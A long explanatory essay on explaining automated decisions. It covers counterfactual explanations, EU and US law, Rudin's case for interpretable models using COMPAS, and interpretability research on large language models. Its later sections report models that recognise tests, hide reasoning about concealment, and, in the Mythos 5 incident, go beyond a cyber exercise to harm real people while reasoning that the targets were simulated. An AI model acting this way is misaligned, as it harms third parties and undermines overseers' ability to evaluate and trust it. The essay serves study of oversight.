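The program raises the number λ until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the desired one. The lender can check the answer by running the model on the altered applicant, even if nobody understands the model.

The reason the applicant hears now depends on how distance is defined. The three researchers suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies from person to person. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 and missed payments by one, a change of 15,000 in income counts as 1.5 and a change of one missed payment counts as 1, so the program reports the missed payment because it is the smaller change. If incomes typically vary by 30,000, the same change in income counts as 0.5, and the program reports the income instead.

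The applicant can't undo a missed payment, so the income figure may be more useful to her for planning. But if the lender has wrongly recorded one of the two missed payments, she needs to know that they affected the decision. The lender could tell her both, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recognise that giving several counterfactuals can be valuable. That is easy with two inputs, but with hundreds there may be far more counterfactuals than anyone would read.

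A normative explanation would explain why a missed payment should lose her three points, which neither counterfactual does. Vredenburgh's causal explanations concern what helps people repay loans, whereas a counterfactual concerns what would change the model's output. Vredenburgh thinks causal explanations would discourage people from chasing superficial signs of merit, as a university might if it built sports facilities only to rise in a ranking.

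### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in the preamble, and scholars disagreed about whether the right existed.

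The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, yet the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. The agency had only calculated the score, and the phone company had made the decision. But under an earlier ruling, the law firm Arthur Cox explains, a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

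The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, and that a system's complexity does not excuse withholding one. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to the woman and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule. The CJEU decided that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. It said the Austrian court might accept an account of how far a change in the woman's data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

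*Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020) draws a similar distinction, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Transparency, as she understands it, requires only that someone disclose information, whereas a good explanation has to suit the people who receive it and their reasons for asking.

A company can't defeat the right simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests in each case. The ruling doesn't require companies to use inherently interpretable models. But the words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation isn't enough, so a company that can't find out what its model did with someone's data will struggle to comply.

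The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, which include AI for credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and an adverse impact on the person. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output.

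The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13. The article now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products listed in Annex I. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

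The amendment did not change Article 86, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date given in *Article 113*. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, and it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. Even then, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could apparently keep an old credit model outside Article 86 for years by not changing its design significantly, but the GDPR would still apply.

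When Vredenburgh was writing, US creditors had to tell consumers the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit. In the loan example, a lender might cite low income and missed payments without saying how much either would have had to change for the loan to be approved. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned lenders not to use algorithms so complex that the lenders couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. This warning comes closer than the European rules to a requirement on the model itself, but it was guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw without changing the law.

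These rules ask for an explanation that someone can use, and none of them requires a model that people can read directly. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Transparent AI* that few regulations define what a sufficient explanation would be.

### Are human decision-makers any clearer?

A loan officer can't inspect her own brain, and the reasons she gives for refusing a loan may not be the ones that moved her. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. People justify what they do by citing their goals and beliefs, not the activity of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should take a similar form, and that accounts of a system's internal architecture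 are usually the wrong thing to ask for.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and they apply this double standard to automated transport. One possible reason is that people know roughly how human eyesight works and how it fails, which helps them judge a driver's claim that she braked because she saw a child. When a self-driving car brakes because it "detected a pedestrian", engineers still have to find out whether it responded to a person or to a picture on a bus. Every car with the same software may also make the same mistake.

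That reply works best for engineers and investigators. A rejected borrower usually has less use for a description of a network's internal parts, so Zerilli and colleagues seem right about that. But their objection doesn't count against Vredenburgh, who applies the right to human bureaucracies as well as to algorithms. She also thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict, partly because explaining them takes less work. A lender can rerun its formula with one fewer missed payment, but a loan officer can't judge the same application again as if for the first time.

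Holding algorithms to the same standard as people would sometimes count against black boxes. In the UK, an employer must give specific reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks for them. Under the same standard, an employer that dismissed someone on a program's advice would also have to give specific reasons, and couldn't refuse because nobody understands the program.

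## Why some hold that black boxes should be replaced by simple models

An employer that can't get specific reasons from a program could switch to one whose reasons anyone can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organisations should do this whenever a decision has serious consequences. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for building inherently interpretable models instead of adding post-hoc explanations to black boxes.

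### Why not just explain the black box?

Engineers sometimes build a second model to explain a black box. Rudin argues that if the second model matched the black box in every case, people could use it alone and wouldn't need the black box. If it doesn't match in every case, some of its explanations are wrong. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and someone who receives one doesn't know whether it is correct. Rudin concludes that people in this position can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.

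An organisation can catch some of these failures by running both models on the same person. If the black box refuses a loan that the second model would have granted, the explanation has failed. A second model that matches the black box's output for a different reason is much harder to catch. Rudin notes that most models for predicting reoffending use age and criminal history but not race, and that all three are correlated in her data. A second model could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that people will be arrested because they are Black, even though the black box doesn't use race. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

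This argument doesn't rule out explanations that are true but incomplete. "The model doesn't use your postcode" can be accurate even though it can't replace the model. Rudin objects that partial explanations often leave out too much. Rudin and colleagues compare a saliency map to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on the roof and the back garden, but not how. That would frustrate a seller who wants to know whether the price is right, though it might satisfy someone who only wants to check that the agent ignored the owner's nationality.

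### COMPAS and the three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It comes with a questionnaire of 137 items, which cover criminal history but also matters such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Rudin compares it with this list of rules, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

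1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found the list, which looks like a rule of thumb, in the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) explains that the program looks for the list with the smallest total of error rate plus a penalty for length. The penalty here is 0.005 per rule, so the program adds a rule only if this corrects at least half a percent of the predictions, or about 31 people in a training set of 6,217. The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, which can form nearly 1.8 million ordered lists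 of three and over a hundred times as many lists of four. It doesn't have to check them all, because the first matching rule decides each case and later rules can't undo its mistakes. If the errors and penalties from a list's first two rules already add up to more than the total for the best complete list found so far, the program discards every list that begins with those two rules. When nothing remains to check, it has proved that no other list built from those conditions scores better on the training data.

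On people left out of the training data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time (46% of the people in the records had been charged with a new crime). The half-point difference between the two could be due to chance in a sample of this size. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) likewise reports that a simple linear predictor and people with little or no expertise in criminal justice each matched COMPAS.

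Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, disputed that study in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. It objected that the rival formula was probably developed and tested on the same sample, which would make the formula look more accurate than it is, and it took the similar scores as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. Angelino and colleagues did hold back a tenth of their records at a time for testing, but they developed and tested their rules in the same county, so the rules might do worse elsewhere.

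The data also have problems. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in the two-year reoffending files that the news organisation ProPublica assembled and Angelino and colleagues used. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It’s COMPASlicated*, warn more generally against using such data as a benchmark without considering the complexities of criminal justice. The comparison is good evidence that COMPAS has no large advantage in Broward County, but it doesn't show that courts should adopt the three rules. Rudin doesn't recommend using them either, but argues that people can see what they do and criticise it.

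### Typing errors

Clerks type the questionnaire answers in by hand, and Rudin argues that a long form makes mistakes likely. If each of 130 items has a 1% chance of containing an error, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error on a form is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of forms would contain a mistake. The three rules need only age, sex and the number of prior offences, so with a 1% chance of error in each entry, about 3% of forms would contain a mistake (1 − 0.99³).

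The comparison exaggerates the danger because most of the questionnaire does not affect the risk scores. According to equivant, the risk assessment has "six inputs only", and most of the other items concern a person's needs. Some of the six inputs combine several answers, however. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker accept that COMPAS's score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137 items. At the same error rate, about 23% of forms would have a mistake in at least one of those items, which is still nearly eight times the figure for the three rules.

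A mistake in a short model can do more damage, though, because each input counts for more. In California, which used a very simple scoring system, someone entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was. The defendant was released and murdered a bystander before his trial. But when a model is short and public, a defendant or prosecutor who knows the facts can quickly check the score.

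Judges also have to combine a score with facts the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Even a judge who does know can't easily tell how much to adjust the score without seeing how many points the defendant got for age or past offences.

These are objections to secrecy and would not apply if COMPAS were published. Rudin says that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner disclosed it. According to Rudin, Wang and Coker, the company describes it as logistic regression, the simple method that the pneumonia project chose over neural networks. A comparison with COMPAS therefore can't show that simple models are as accurate as complicated ones. Angelino and colleagues provide better evidence, because their rule lists were also about as accurate on these data as random forests, which combine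 many decision trees and are too complex to read.

### Did COMPAS use race?

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Part of its evidence was a model that predicted COMPAS scores from factors such as age, criminal history and race. Race had a large effect even after the model accounted for the other factors, and ProPublica concluded that being Black raised a person's score.

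In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out part of COMPAS's secret formula. They plotted scores against age and assumed that the lowest score at each age belonged to someone with no criminal history, so that only age affected it. COMPAS's manual implied that these lowest scores would lie on a straight line, but they fell steeply with age among young adults and more gently later. ProPublica had sorted people into three broad age groups, so an 18-year-old was treated the same as a 24-year-old. If the Black defendants in a group were younger on average than the white ones, an effect of age could appear in ProPublica's model as an effect of race.

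Rudin, Wang and Coker subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the general score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding race to their most accurate model reduced its typical error only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, beyond any link through age and criminal history. But they couldn't verify this conclusion because they lacked 22 of the 26 questionnaire items used to calculate the general score, including every item on work, education and drug use. The company replied that the manual's formula was an informal description, which seems to confirm that the actual formula treats age differently.

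The episode supports Rudin's warning that an explanatory model can fit well and still give the wrong reasons, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Angelino and colleagues found that COMPAS and their own rule lists both had higher false positive rates for Black people, meaning that among people who were not rearrested, both more often predicted arrest for those who were Black. Anyone can confirm by reading the rule lists that they don't use race, and the best lists left it out even when CORELS could have used it, but the difference in error rates remains.

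### The Rashomon set

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set contains all models with accuracy within some small margin of the best, say one percentage point. Rudin argues that if this set is large and its members differ widely in their predictions, it probably includes some models that simpler functions can approximate well, and therefore some simple models.

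A larger set of accurate models is more likely to contain one simple enough to read. As a rough illustration, suppose that one in 10,000 accurate models is that simple, and that the models in the set are like random draws. A set of 100 would then have about a 1% chance of containing a readable model, while a set of 50,000 would have about a 99% chance. Real models aren't random draws, however, and for some problems the share of readable ones may be zero. Rudin presents the argument as a reason to look for a simple model, but doesn't promise that one always exists.

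In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an AIhub interview published in August 2026, Rudin says she and her collaborators have since proved results about when simple models should do well. The key condition is noise in the data. For example, two young men may have identical records, but one finds work and stays out of trouble while the other is arrested again. No model, however complex, can predict both outcomes from the records. With enough cases like this, the data can't support a complex pattern, and simple models perform as well as complex ones. Rudin thinks this describes many decisions about loans, crime and health.

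Breiman drew a different conclusion than Rudin about which models to use. He recommended algorithmic models, which treat the process behind the data as unknown, as "a more accurate and informative alternative" even on smaller datasets (quoted in Recht 2026, *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*). The Rashomon effect by itself implies only that there is a choice between models. Rudin's conclusion also requires that one of those models be readable and that someone can find it, which may take a lot of computation and expertise.

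Two equally accurate models may disagree about the same applicant, so the choice between them can matter a great deal to that person. Rudin sees this variety as an opportunity, and her laboratory computes large numbers of equally good models so that experts can choose one that makes sense to them or meets a further requirement, such as fairness. But an applicant rejected by one model may reasonably ask why the lender didn't use another that would have accepted them. Being able to read the model makes that question easier to discuss, but it doesn't explain the lender's choice.

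### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that a model has to give up accuracy to become easier to understand, though many researchers assume this. A widely known graph from DARPA, an American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but she points out that it has no units on its axes and no data behind it.

Her view comes partly from a project with the energy company Con Edison to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The data included barely intelligible repair notes and cable records from the nineteenth century. She first tried a black box, which recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and helped correct both. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the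 data, but the corrections brought significant improvements, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones.

This is persuasive evidence that readable models help people find faults in messy data, but weaker evidence that the final model has to be readable, because engineers could have trained a black box on the corrected data. That might have gained them almost nothing, given how little the algorithms differed. The project also had no comparison group of engineers who worked with a black box and post-hoc explanations.

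In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports that the interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes. The pneumonia research had a similar result, with its later readable model doing slightly better than the opaque methods.

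All these problems involve tables of meaningful facts, such as age or income. Rudin and colleagues accept that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely short, but they deny that interpretability in general has this effect, because a longer model can also be readable. The distinction is fair, but it makes their claim harder to test, because they let each field decide what counts as interpretable and revise the definition as work proceeds. If a critic found a trade-off under one definition, they could always suggest trying another.

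In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) choose a measure of interpretability and then calculate the best accuracy possible at each level. One of their examples predicts a child's age from height and weight. With both measurements, the average squared error is 0.25. Their figures imply that the best formula using height alone has an error of about 0.42, so leaving out weight raises it by about 0.17. But the more accurate formula predicts a lower age for the heavier of two children of the same height, which may puzzle anyone who knows that older children tend to be heavier. The accuracy lost by using a simpler model varies from problem to problem, and is sometimes close to zero.

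If an interpretable model is less accurate than a black box, someone has to decide whether to accept the loss. In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz say that most of their colleagues think this decision requires a moral judgement, because either choice exposes people to some risk of error. Grote and Buchholz think it can often be settled by asking which model gives better knowledge for a particular purpose. They argue that once the purpose and setting are clear, either some model is both accurate and interpretable or one option clearly gives better knowledge.

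This works well where Rudin is right, since choosing a simple model then sacrifices no accuracy. It also seems right for a scientist who wants to discover a mechanism, since she would learn little from an accurate model she couldn't read. It is less convincing for public decisions, because specifying the purpose may already involve a moral choice. A court that wants the fewest wrong predictions might prefer a slightly more accurate black box, but it might not if it also wants defendants to be able to contest their scores. The court can't use statistics to decide which of these aims to adopt.

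### A rule against unnecessary black boxes

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would let organisations use a black box but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker rule might achieve a good deal, since organisations would have to try a simple model before dismissing it. The stronger rule would require a regulator to decide how hard a company must look before it can say that no interpretable model performs as well.

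The main obstacle to replacing black boxes may be commercial. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, but few customers would pay repeatedly for three rules that a judge could memorise. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes an article in which the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril makes the same point. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Some companies also say that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that in a well-designed system, people raise their scores by improving what the scores measure, such as their creditworthiness. But some useful predictors don't influence the outcome, and people could change those without becoming any better at repaying loans.

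### Text and images

The most serious objection to Rudin's position is that simple models perform far worse than neural networks on open-ended work with images and text. No short list of rules can recognise a bird from its pixels or answer arbitrary questions in English. The argument from noise is also weaker for these tasks. Whether a defendant will be arrested again depends on much that isn't in the file, but a clear photograph of a sparrow contains nearly everything needed to identify it, so a complex model can outperform a simple one by more.

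For images, Rudin proposes making the neural network itself more interpretable. She describes a network that learns typical parts of each kind of bird, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these examples and chooses a species from a weighted sum of the similarities. The network uses these comparisons to make its prediction, so they are not an explanation added afterwards. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. Feng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, have since found ways to generate many equally accurate image models that predict using concepts people understand.

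These networks are much easier to follow than an ordinary one, but less transparent than three rules. They make their comparisons in a layer added to the end of a conventional neural network, whose earlier layers turn pixels into the numbers being compared. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched one throat to another, but not necessarily which similarity produced the match. The highlighted patch might look just as convincing if the match was based on lighting.

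In a familiar thought experiment, a patient must choose between a human surgeon and a more accurate robot that nobody understands. Although the patient still has to choose until someone builds an interpretable robot, Rudin and colleagues say that building one would remove the dilemma and that the evidence so far suggests it is possible.

Rudin told AIhub that "we currently have no idea how to make large language models interpretable," because researchers don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. In another interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, she compares a language model to a smoothie, in which nobody can tell where any ingredient went. She accepts black boxes when mistakes matter little or when a person can check and correct the output, as with the outlines of organs in a medical scan. That covers a language model that drafts a letter for someone to read before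 sending, but not one that advises a patient who can't judge the advice.

Rudin's proposed ban wouldn't cover that case either, because it applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well. In the Gulan interview she goes further and says that policymakers should forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless there is a compelling reason to use one. A hospital could argue that the lack of any comparable alternative is such a reason. Rudin could reply that the hospital should not use the model for that purpose, but she would then have to argue that the harm from its opacity outweighs the benefit of its advice. She could no longer base her argument on equal accuracy.

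## Why some AI developers want to read the inner workings of large models

A company whose product is a large language model can't follow Rudin's advice to replace it with something simpler, because nobody knows how to build a simple model that does the same work. Some of these companies are instead trying to read the networks they have already trained, mainly for safety. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for this approach in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He also has a commercial interest, since he hopes interpretability will help the company sell to industries that need explanations for decisions.

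### Aims that nobody chose

Amodei compares training a language model to growing a plant, because a gardener chooses the soil and the trellis but can't predict the plant's exact structure. Training rewards a model for its outputs but doesn't specify how the model produces them internally, so a model may become what researchers call misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers never intended.

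Amodei worries most about models that deceive people or seek power. Suppose developers reward a model for reports that reviewers approve of. One version discloses its mistakes, while another discloses only those the reviewers would probably notice and may well get the higher score. The developers could ask the model which version it is, but Amodei likens this to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, because the answer may be informative but shouldn't be relied on.

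Deception is harder to test for than the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, because a deceptive model might give good answers whenever someone was checking. The pneumonia networks had no tendency to behave differently when examined.

Amodei conceded in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions. Experiments had shown models lying, but only after somewhat artificial training. He blamed the lack of evidence partly on the models' opacity, because nobody could catch a model "red-handed" in deceitful thought. But if opacity hides the evidence, the lack of it doesn't show whether models deceive or seek power. Developers therefore have a reason to look inside models, but they can't infer from this argument how likely they are to find anything bad.

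He expects other benefits as well. Users sometimes trick a model into giving out dangerous information, for instance about weapons, and developers discover each trick only when someone tries it. If developers could see what a model knows and how it comes to reveal that knowledge, they might be able to block such tricks systematically.

### A scan that stays out of training

Amodei wants a checkup for models, similar to a medical MRI scan, that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, attempts to gain power and weaknesses that users could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems and scan it again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment.

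The scan has to stay independent of training. Amodei compares it to a test set, the examples that engineers hold back so that a model can't learn the answers. If developers trained a model until the scan found no deception, they would reward any change that produced that result, whether the model became honest or learned to deceive in a way the scan misses. He therefore advises developers to be very hesitant about training production models directly on interpretability results.

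Even choosing between models on the basis of a scan weakens it. Suppose a scan catches 90% of deceptive models, and a company trains 20 versions that are all deceptive. If the scan's misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A company that released the first version to pass the scan would probably release a deceptive model, even though the scan is right nine times out of ten. Amodei recognises this problem and recommends against using the results too often to adjust a single production run. This limits the medical comparison, because a doctor can scan a tumour as often as necessary without making it harder to detect.

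He doesn't want governments to mandate such scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He wants them to make companies disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability.

### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests are informative only if a model acts in the test as it would in real use. Suppose that it misbehaves in a fraction p of the situations it treats as real, recognises a fraction r of its tests, and always behaves well in those. Then

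measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × p.

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time except when it recognises a test, and it recognises half its tests, the developers measure a rate of 5%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, they measure 0.5%. The model looks ten times safer, although its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. Running more tests would overcome some of the statistical limits of testing, but here it would only give a more precise estimate of the misleadingly low rate.

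There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Claude models could distinguish testing from real use.

The problem became more pressing after an incident in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access switched on. In some runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then placed a range of models in similar but fully simulated situations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Newer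 Claude models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, so AISI's researchers couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the tests explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In an earlier analysis of separate incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased over time across its released models, and suggested that changes in training were responsible. Both explanations may be partly right. Counting bad actions in tests can't distinguish between them, because the count would fall under either one.

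A model can also look worse than it is if its reasoning treats its surroundings as a simulation, because it may then do things it wouldn't do to real people. Testers can't discount misbehaviour on those grounds alone, however, because Mythos 5 described real people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

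### Reading what the model writes

Developers can look for a model's reasons without examining its activations by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that current language models usually write out before they act or answer. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on it heavily when investigating an incident and say they couldn't have understood what happened without it. But the model they were investigating wrote that text, and they don't know how to verify it.

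When the researchers asked whether the person it was targeting was real, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for saying no. Every invalid argument they found, from any model, favoured that answer. They call this motivated reasoning and think it probably served to complete the assigned task, though they describe their evidence about causes as indirect. Such reasoning can mislead a person or program monitoring the chain of thought because it makes a harmful action look acceptable.

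Direct questions were no more reliable a guide to behaviour. When asked, most of the models tested said that continuing would harm real people, yet they often continued when the researchers let them resume the task. This supports Amodei's doubts about asking models. However, the researchers found the mismatch without reading any activations, by changing the information the models received and comparing their answers with their actions. Behavioural experiments can evidently reveal a lot about a model that doesn't recognise them as tests.

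### What looking inside has achieved

Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic tried out its interpretability tools. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" had to find it. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools.

The experiment's results were easier to check than those from a study of an ordinary model, because the red team knew the right answer. But the blue teams knew there was something to find. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is a flaw, and has to decide when to stop looking and how seriously to take an alarm that may be false. A flaw that people planted may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident. And a team's success with interpretability tools doesn't prove that it needed them. Showing that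 would require comparing equally skilled teams with and without the tools.

Interpretability has had a more direct use in assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but this result was unreliable because the model was far better than earlier ones at recognising tests.

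The researchers recorded Sonnet 4.5's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and on prompts such as "you are talking to a real user", and took the difference. This difference is a steering vector, a list of numbers used to push a model's activations in a chosen direction. The researchers subtracted it from the activations while the model worked. For example, suppose three neurons have activations of (5, 2, 1) on the first kind of prompt and (1, 2, 3) on the second. The difference is (4, 0, −2). If their activations in a new test are (6, 3, 0), subtracting the difference leaves (2, 3, 2). Subtracting the vector seemed to stop Sonnet 4.5 from treating the situation as a test, so the researchers could go back to measuring how it behaved.

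A model might misbehave more after such a change because it no longer recognises the test, or because the change has damaged it more generally. Subtracting an arbitrary list of numbers of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations, since it should cause similar damage without specifically affecting the model's recognition of tests. Even so, the method addresses the problem that makes behavioural testing unreliable, without requiring anyone to understand the rest of the network.

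Anthropic has used interpretability to look for thoughts that a model doesn't express. When it analysed the internals of early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, it found reasoning about concealment that was missing from the chain of thought. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text. Build Fast with AI's *Anthropic Reveals Claude's Hidden Reasoning* (2026) reports that the company used this method to find that Claude suspected it was being tested, without saying so, in up to 26% of benchmark interactions. If the translations are faithful, counting only the suspicions written in the chain of thought would underestimate how often the model recognises a test.

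### The target for 2027

In 2025 Amodei was confident that within five to ten years researchers could use interpretability to reliably diagnose even very advanced models. He feared this might be too late, since AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Anthropic now reports using interpretability regularly to assess its models' alignment. In May 2026, it promised in its public safety roadmap that these assessments would draw on interpretability research and that it would check its methods on intentionally misaligned models, with a target date of 1 October. On 19 October, it reported that interpretability had become an important part of the assessments and that evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards, the reports that developers publish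 on how they tested a model. Anthropic had also tested its arguments for its models' alignment on intentionally misaligned models, though less extensively than planned.

In the same update, the company retired the goal in its current form while it considers which goals would be most effective for alignment. The roadmap doesn't mention the 2027 target. A method can contribute evidence to every system card and still miss most problems, and people disagree about the newer Claude models on a question that a reliable scan should settle. The target therefore looks unlikely to be met early in 2027, although Anthropic uses these methods on real models much more than it did when Amodei wrote.

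### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks but has become disappointed with that programme, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. Many researchers had seen these as a way to deal with neurons that perform several functions at once. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons do this because the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

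A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It re-expresses a layer's activations as a sum,

activations ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …,

where each d is a list of numbers representing one feature and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training keeps the sum close to the original activations while pushing most of the strengths to zero. Ideally a person can then read off the few features that are active. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million would be 3% of the total at best.

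DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on this technique. At first the team measured how well the autoencoders could reconstruct a network's activations in an interpretable form. Nanda says he learned little from improving that score, because he couldn't tell from it whether the technique was useful. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the score was an incomplete specification of what the researchers wanted.

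The team then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks and published disappointing results in March 2025. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, sparse autoencoders performed worse than steering vectors and linear probes. A linear probe is a linear model whose inputs are a network's activations. To detect requests for help with weapons, for example, researchers would collect harmful and harmless requests, record the network's activations on each, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups.

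Probes probably did better because they are trained on examples of the concept they have to detect. A sparse autoencoder is trained without such examples, so it may split the concept a researcher wants across several features or miss it. But not needing examples helps when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Nanda says that sparse autoencoders were "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations his team hadn't expected. A probe for deception needs examples of deception, but Amodei also worries about aims that nobody has thought to look for. The results therefore count more against using sparse autoencoders to detect known concepts than against using them to find new ones to detect.

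### The pragmatic approach

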